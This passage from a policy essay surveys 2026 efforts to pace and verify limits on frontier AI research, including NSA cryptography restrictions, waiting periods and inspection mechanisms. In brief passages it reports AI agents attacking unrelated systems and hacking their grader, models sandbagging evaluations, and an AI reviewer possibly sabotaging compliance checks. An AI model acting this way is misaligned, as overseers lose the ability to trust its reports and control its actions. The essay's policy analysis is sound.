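A restriction on AI research by subject is already being tried in the United States for *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In July 2026 Anthropic still published such work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

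AI companies were telling the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because officials worried that China might steal the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, led the effort.

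*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google had practically stopped in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 2 December the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than believed.

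Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said these had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not announce a pause. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies were restricting access to their cryptographic research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they would not publish their methods.

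The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA might see any important finding first, and companies might have to stop customers from using their models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

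OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions because its interest in encryption is so strong. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees with slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also thinks that attacks on cryptography make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement and made the similar point that people come to trust a system because many attempts to break it have failed.

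Research on breaking ciphers is easier to define than the general capability research in Article VIII, since a mathematician can usually tell whether a project is trying to break one. But purpose does not help separate permitted from prohibited work, because attackers and defenders look for the same weaknesses.

Stopping the projects also leaves the models' ability in place. If VandeHei's account is right, the models can threaten encryption because they have become good at difficult mathematics, and nobody has proposed to stop them from becoming good at it. A user with access to a strong enough model might repeat the work, which explains why the NSA wants limits on customers as well as researchers.

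The case for keeping the details secret is stronger than the case for stopping the research. Companies and governments need time to change their systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods gives everyone some of that time. If the research stops, defenders may not learn which other systems they need to replace. The main argument for stopping it is that someone could steal the discoveries if the companies cannot protect them.

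A lab that pauses also loses ground to rivals that keep working. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead, though the comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to models in general and not to code-breaking.

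### Objections and replies

Critics of Article VIII can object on free speech grounds, because the article would stop people from publishing and teaching banned research. The *Progressive* case left the question open in American law. The drafters also cite US export controls, which treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. That precedent is awkward because the government ultimately failed to control strong encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion.

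Scher and colleagues reply that they also dislike the restriction but consider it necessary because the alternative could be human extinction. They suggest that governments begin by limiting funding and publication. In the United States, limiting funding would be legally much easier than limiting publication, because the government can decline to pay for research without forbidding anyone to write about it. But funding limits, like the American rules on biological research, would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

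Vague rules make the problem worse, since a cautious university might cancel lawful projects if it cannot tell where the boundary is. The draft would let researchers ask the Research Controls division whether their work is permitted. American nuclear officials do a similar job when they decide what counts as Restricted Data. Asking the division would help a researcher with a well-defined proposal more than one who does not yet know what an experiment will show. The division would also need to answer quickly, and the draft sets no deadline for its replies on research.

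Governments could abuse such powers by calling a critic's work restricted or favouring companies close to the ruling party. The drafters acknowledge that tracking researchers and monitoring training could serve an authoritarian state. They argue that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. To limit abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

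Their comparison will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. The cryptography dispute also shows how hard transparency would be. The companies and the government kept their discussions secret for months, and VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. Because the NSA breaks codes, it would also gain an advantage from seeing every new weakness first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the US government classified it, as the "born secret" rule has long allowed in theory for nuclear discoveries.

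Restricting research also means losing some of its benefits. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones. In the best case, he wrote, people would gain real confidence in the replacements. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some useful capabilities, but it would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, which would preserve many benefits in medicine and industry. Fields such as cryptography and mathematics would benefit less, because much of their recent progress has come from more capable general models.

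The last objection is that the knowledge has already spread. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This argument is strong against a purely American rule but weaker against a treaty that includes China and most other countries, which is why the drafters insist on one. They expect a ban to slow new discoveries, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and because progress is harder without colleagues, conferences and published results. They do not claim that it could make anyone forget how to train today's models.

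## Limiting frontier AI at testing, internal use and release

A rule can also apply at a particular stage of the work, as the ABM Treaty's ban on field tests did, so that nobody has to judge what a project is about. Most AI law already works this way, usually applying at release. In 2026 several people proposed applying rules earlier, when a company starts using a new model for its own research.

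### What the law leaves free

One of the EU AI Act's two research exemptions covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. For example, the Act does not apply to a model that a university group trains only to study how proteins fold. A company that intends to sell its model cannot use this exemption, however much research goes into the model.

The other exemption matters more to frontier developers. It covers research, testing and development on any model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a model and spend months testing it before most of its duties begin. But it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the compute threshold for extra duties, which may be before training ends.

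It is less clear whether the Act's duties apply to internal use. According to the preamble, they should not apply to a model that a developer uses for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company used an unreleased frontier model to design its next one, it could cite the exemption for internal processes, and a regulator could respond that the duties still apply because the model poses systemic risk.

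California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Although it defines deployment only as making a model available to a third party, it also requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These requirements don't prohibit internal use. New York's amended act follows California's closely.

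China proposed a different line in October 2026, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

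The exemption is sensible because nobody can take back a published method. The draft also does not restrict research inside China, so it would affect who gets a new technology more than whether anyone develops it.

### Looking for AI's field test

The ABM Treaty's field tests were both visible and early. Four stages of AI work might play the same part.

| Stage | Who can observe it | Danger by then |
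|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | The developer, the data centre's operator and any inspectors; satellites can see the building | No new model yet |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The developer and testers it admits | A capable model exists, and someone could steal it |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and any evaluators working among them | The model can help to build its successor, or sabotage the work |
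| Release | Everyone | Customers can misuse the model, and nobody can recall published weights |

A limit that applies at the start of a training run leaves the most time to act. But an outsider who sees a busy data centre cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do.

In a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Unlike a weapons field test, it happens indoors, and outsiders learn of it only if the company tells them. A company can also use a model without evaluating it, or might train the model to do badly on the evaluation on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging, partly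 by training the model further on the tested tasks.

Work inside a company can also reach the outside world by accident. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a case from that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei (2026) says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

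People put a model to work at two stages, internal deployment and release. Everyone can see a release, but almost nobody outside the company can see internal deployment, which may start months earlier. Regulating internal deployment by treaty or law therefore requires people on site who can observe it.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's models do a great deal of work inside the company before release, so it matters that release comes late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, however, because a team can write eight times as much without making eight times as many discoveries.

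METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

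That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If the true pace is twice the old one and the causes add up, Anthropic would still progress at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, so AI would account for about 40 per cent of its current progress. A rule that began at release would not limit any of AI's contribution to that progress.

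Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

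The evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. In October the company reported no significant speed-up from AI and said that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). By the end of November it was crediting self-improvement for recent gains in its Gemini models (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

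A rule that limits only release can widen the gap in access between a company and the public. Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse. The delay protects people from misuse, but as long as staff can use the models, it also extends the time that only the company has them.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. The AI Futures Project responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options, described as tentative, that the United States could adopt alone. The federal government would impose them, and outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance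 with most of them.

- **A temporary pause** would stop all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Companies could still earn money by running existing models for customers.
- **Compute shares** would require a company to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. At most 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable.
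- **A limit on the models used for research** would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. They could still train and release newer ones.
- **A risk cap** would let a company do whatever it liked as long as outside assessors put the resulting risk of catastrophe below a set level.

The second option does not require separating safety research from capability research. A company may label its work however it likes, but it has to publish the results and nearly all the code. If it used this share to make its models more capable, its competitors would benefit from work it alone had paid for. However, researchers may keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules worked.

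Companies could also cheat by disguising research as work for customers. A company might pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, then buy the data back. So the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

The limit on older models comes closest to a field-test line, because it leaves a new model unrestricted until someone uses it for AI research. The public would also get a model before the company could use it to design the next one, whereas now the company can use it first. However, auditors would have to decide when a model is helping with AI research. They could probably recognise a request to design a new training method, but a request to speed up a database might serve either the research team or the accounts department.

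The group's example of a risk cap is a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month for each company. Three companies at that level would together reach a 40 per cent risk in about 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high, and notes that the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. The group chose 1 per cent because it assumed that an unrestricted race would carry a 75 per cent risk and that China might not slow down.

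In August the group considered a well-run risk cap ideal, but warned that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is harder to abuse because it is the same for everyone. By December the group thought a system based on risk assessments was the wrong way to start.

Its members also disagreed about whether to impose strict limits immediately. All of them would impose them around the point when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

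### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were the speed at which AI had begun to build better AI and the swarm incident at OpenAI. Pacing, in his sense, means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

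Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules got in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

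He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he saw little use for extra time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and several duties would begin well before release. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if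 the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure.

The speed limit restricts the internal use of new models for research. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Other uses of the new model would remain allowed, as would research with older models. Amodei wanted a line somewhere between two extremes. He sees no harm in using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as companies have done for years. But he thinks no company should let a model build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

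His last principle resembles the AI Futures Project's risk cap. Once a model's capabilities passed a threshold, the company could not train or deploy it without a matching improvement in safety and security.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Amodei's November essay also reports several steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily:

- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
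- It has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it. The 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop them without breaking any law.

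### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period needs a definite starting point. Training can continue for months, during which developers save many versions of a model, called *checkpoints*. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a *hash* of each checkpoint it plans to use. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, so the auditor can later check which version the developer used without holding a copy. The wait would start when the auditor received the hash, and until the wait ended, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

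A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting one large advance into many small ones, none of which was "significant". annawang would prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered a new wait. The company could continue to train a checkpoint during the wait, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

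The proposal still leaves auditors to tell safety testing from capability research.

Two sets of estimates of how much time these measures would gain broadly agree. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, so their agreement does not confirm the model.

| Measure | Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
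|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 126 days until superintelligence, for a 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | 37 days |
| One six-week delay to a training run | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |

The effects are small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A six-week delay to a training run matters even less if the company uses the time to find better training methods. Lifland thinks his estimate for that delay is a little too low. Gould and Bostock point out that these effects fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

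The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day promise is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly does not help and the driver needs to stop. A short wait could still be useful practice, as Lifland says, because companies and auditors would learn how to run a longer one.

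### Who should set the pace

The chief executives of several rival companies quickly welcomed Amodei's September essay, but the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) criticized it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation, and that the Federal Trade Commission could already do far more to hold companies responsible for harm.

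Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid employees to end up applying for jobs at the same company. He thinks the arrangement would be less like modern bank supervision than like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

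The METR assessment gives Karpf some support, since Anthropic decided what the public could read. But METR took no payment, said openly that Anthropic had redacted key evidence, and reached a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) highlighted the contrast between that conclusion and the calls for a slowdown. Voluntary evaluators can evidently inform the public, but they have no power to stop a company from going ahead.

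Amodei's November outline answers part of the objection, because the law would require evaluators and let the government block a model. But only weeks earlier, Anthropic had been lobbying Congress with a different draft bill, which the press obtained in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might even make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas about pacing were too new to include, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

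A legal requirement to test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which a US government centre would have to test each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. The test would be almost meaningless if the centre had a small staff.

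OpenAI also says that no single company should decide the pace, and in *A blueprint for a federal framework* it leaves the choice to democratic processes. That principle is right, but it gives a company no guidance while no such process exists. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and start again if its competitors did not follow. This would test whether competitors were willing to slow down, with limited disadvantage to the company that went first.

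### The worry about foreign rivals

Amodei rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks the United States can slow down only so far, because its companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He would protect that lead with tighter export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of the plan but agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

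The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models and using American methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. On these figures, the United States could adopt a 60-to-90-day waiting period and still keep its lead. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as one of Reuters' sources said in the dispute over cryptography, the waiting period would leave little margin.

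Lifland starts from the same lead but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any national lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. He therefore disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Someone who expects to solve it in a year or two can rely on domestic rules, but a ten-year effort would require an agreement that China will keep.

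Theft complicates both positions, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. A faster American programme may therefore give China a better model to steal. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed its research and used the time to improve security. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its six-week delay.

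## Checking compliance with limits on AI research

A slowdown that lasted for years would need an agreement between the United States and China, and neither government would trust the other to comply without checks. Besides thinking, which inspectors cannot observe, AI research needs chips, electricity and people with rare skills. Inspectors could track most of these in a large project, though there may be very little to observe in a small one.

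### What inspectors could see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, partly because several small ones can work together as one. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record where each chip goes. They could begin at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips might report their own location, but only if engineers can stop owners from tampering with them.

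A data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic give some idea of what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could catch a deceptive state from power readings alone. They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising, because chips exchange much more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions. For example, a group of 128 chips might communicate freely with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. This limit would do little to stop research, however, because 128 H100s working at 40 per cent of capacity could complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a little over two days.

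*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would place declared data centres under continuous monitoring. Operators would report what their chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to see if the results matched. Where no check was good enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Nuclear inspectors already work on a similar scale, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

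Inspectors could also compare the chip-hours a data centre has available with the chip-hours they can account for. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 7.1 million of them. The missing 100,000 are 1.4 per cent of the total, but at 40 per cent utilisation they could supply about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is more than the draft allows for further training of an existing model.

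Inspectors would learn the most about a research project from its code, which is also what companies least want to show them. Staff are easier to identify. The drafters counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models, allowed for companies that publish no such lists, and estimated that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. A few hundred of them may be essential to frontier work. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics.

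### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Under Article IX of the draft, each state would assign a domestic agency to explain the restrictions to researchers who work close to the boundary, punish violations, and securely collect reports of accidental discoveries. The treaty's Research Controls division could also arrange interviews, track where former AI researchers now work, and place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations.

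A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to protect the researcher from misconduct by foreign officials. But the researcher would then be less likely to answer frankly if that government had ordered the secret work.

The drafters' precedent for tracking researchers is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A ban on frontier research could put many AI specialists out of work, and paying them to do other work might prevent more violations than watching them would.

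Article X would also protect whistleblowers by voiding any contract that stops them from reporting a violation and requiring states to offer asylum to them and their families. It would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. These would be harder to start than inspections under the chemical convention, because the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

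### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, but did not specify what the ban would cover. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations and five for checking declared chips. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which Scher admits is not verification in the usual sense. Within each group, he informally ranked the mechanisms by their benefits and drawbacks.

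Detecting a covert project would start with a whistleblower, such as an employee or supplier, who would report it through a secure channel, anonymously if they wished. Scher models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could then look for evidence to support the tip, such as payments for chips or unusual hiring, and an international judge might authorise a search.

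Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. But they may work too late, as they did against the Soviet biological programme, and an AI project might take only months.

**Declared laboratories.** Here Scher puts automated code review at the top:

1. The laboratory gives a screening program access to its code, experiment logs and research documents.
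2. The program looks for restricted research, such as a new training algorithm.
3. It reports only what matters for compliance, without showing the code to an inspector.
4. People examine the cases it flags.

Outsiders would need to know that the laboratory had submitted everything, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer had not sabotaged the check. Full-time auditors could help establish that the laboratory had submitted everything. So could independent tests of its models, because an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the limits on compute or research. Scher also lists signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, which would take little effort but would not stop a competent cheat.

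A secret laboratory might invent a method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it in a large, monitored data centre to get the full benefit. Scher therefore proposes that developers submit the code for their training runs on monitored chips. Inspectors, probably with automated tools, would check that every method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

Like the ABM Treaty's line at field testing, the check catches work when it becomes large enough to see. It would be especially useful if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods bring most of their gains at scale. But it would not stop a state from applying its discoveries in a secret data centre.

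**Limits on spread.** Scher's first choice is to prevent the creation of models that can do AI research. An agreement might cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the most a model can do. Prevention may also come too late, because Anthropic's models already do part of the company's research. Governments could still try to limit the spread of such models with better security and rules against publishing weights, though Scher doubts that a company could keep out a well-resourced state.

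Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the penalties alone would stop most of this research, and inspectors could concentrate on a small number of determined violators.

### Small clusters and automated research

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since many useful experiments need only a few chips. At present a secret project also needs experts, whom other people may notice, question or persuade to talk, for instance by offering them asylum. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so it could avoid the risk of being exposed by its experts.

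One response is to monitor what people ask AI systems to do. Classifiers could scan the requests and answers on declared chips and flag restricted research, much as companies already look for attempts to build weapons. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would give real confidence only if it covered almost every cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest building models that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years' work could probably achieve this for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely hard for more capable ones.

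Automation helps inspectors in one way, because close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people. Scher warns that governments could use many of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Reading every request to an AI system would also expose the people who made the requests.

The drafters wrote in 2025 that monitoring was easier because existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. They expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that much of that early advantage is already gone.

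### Six layers for large projects

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier task. It covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller computers. Inspectors would have to confirm four things: that declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, that declared data centres do nothing else on a large scale, and that no large cluster is hidden. All four checks would have to work, because a cheat would exploit the weakest.

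Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Reveals most about how chips are used | Unsolved technical problems; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
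| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples | Could be added to existing chips | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
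| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | A state can act alone | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on the last three layers, which depend on people, because the technical layers still need a lot of development. A small, loyal team in a closed building could defeat all three at once, although Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. They also leave out most of the small experiments that a research ban would cover.

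They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They do not expect it to prevent violations forever, since chips and algorithms keep improving. This limited aim is more realistic than a permanent ban, but it assumes that good defences exist and that governments will build them in time.

### When openness exposes secrets

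A check that works perfectly can still be unacceptable to the state being checked. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is so rare because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can threaten its security, according to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

To reassure a rival, a state must reveal enough for the rival to notice cheating, but the same information may show the rival what to attack or copy. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely reveal, they cannot reach an agreement, even one that would benefit both. The United States raised a similar objection to biological inspections in 2001. The ABM Treaty mostly avoided the problem, because satellites could count launchers without revealing how the interceptors worked.

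Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Inspectors need less access when a project is easy to distinguish, and they learn fewer unrelated secrets when it is separate from the rest of the economy.

That might describe a government project with its own data centres, but not today's leading companies, which build their most capable models to sell and may use the same chips for research and for serving customers. A ban on research methods fits the argument even less well, because inspectors would have to read the code of laboratories doing lawful work. Exposing AI secrets is also unusually damaging, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model.

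Baker and colleagues hope to reduce how much developers must reveal by using *Confidential Computing*, a security feature in some chips. Both sides would agree on a test program in advance. The developer would supply its encrypted model, the chip would run only the agreed program, and inspectors would see only the result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could still break current versions of Confidential Computing.

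Even a secure version would not persuade an intelligence agency to open its data centres. The draft agreement would therefore permit more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Neither government would be likely to sign without a concession like this, but sensitive sites are also the most natural places for a government to put a secret project.

### Gan's model of a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries could maintain a pause. In his scenario, one country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At the start, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, it has less to learn from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

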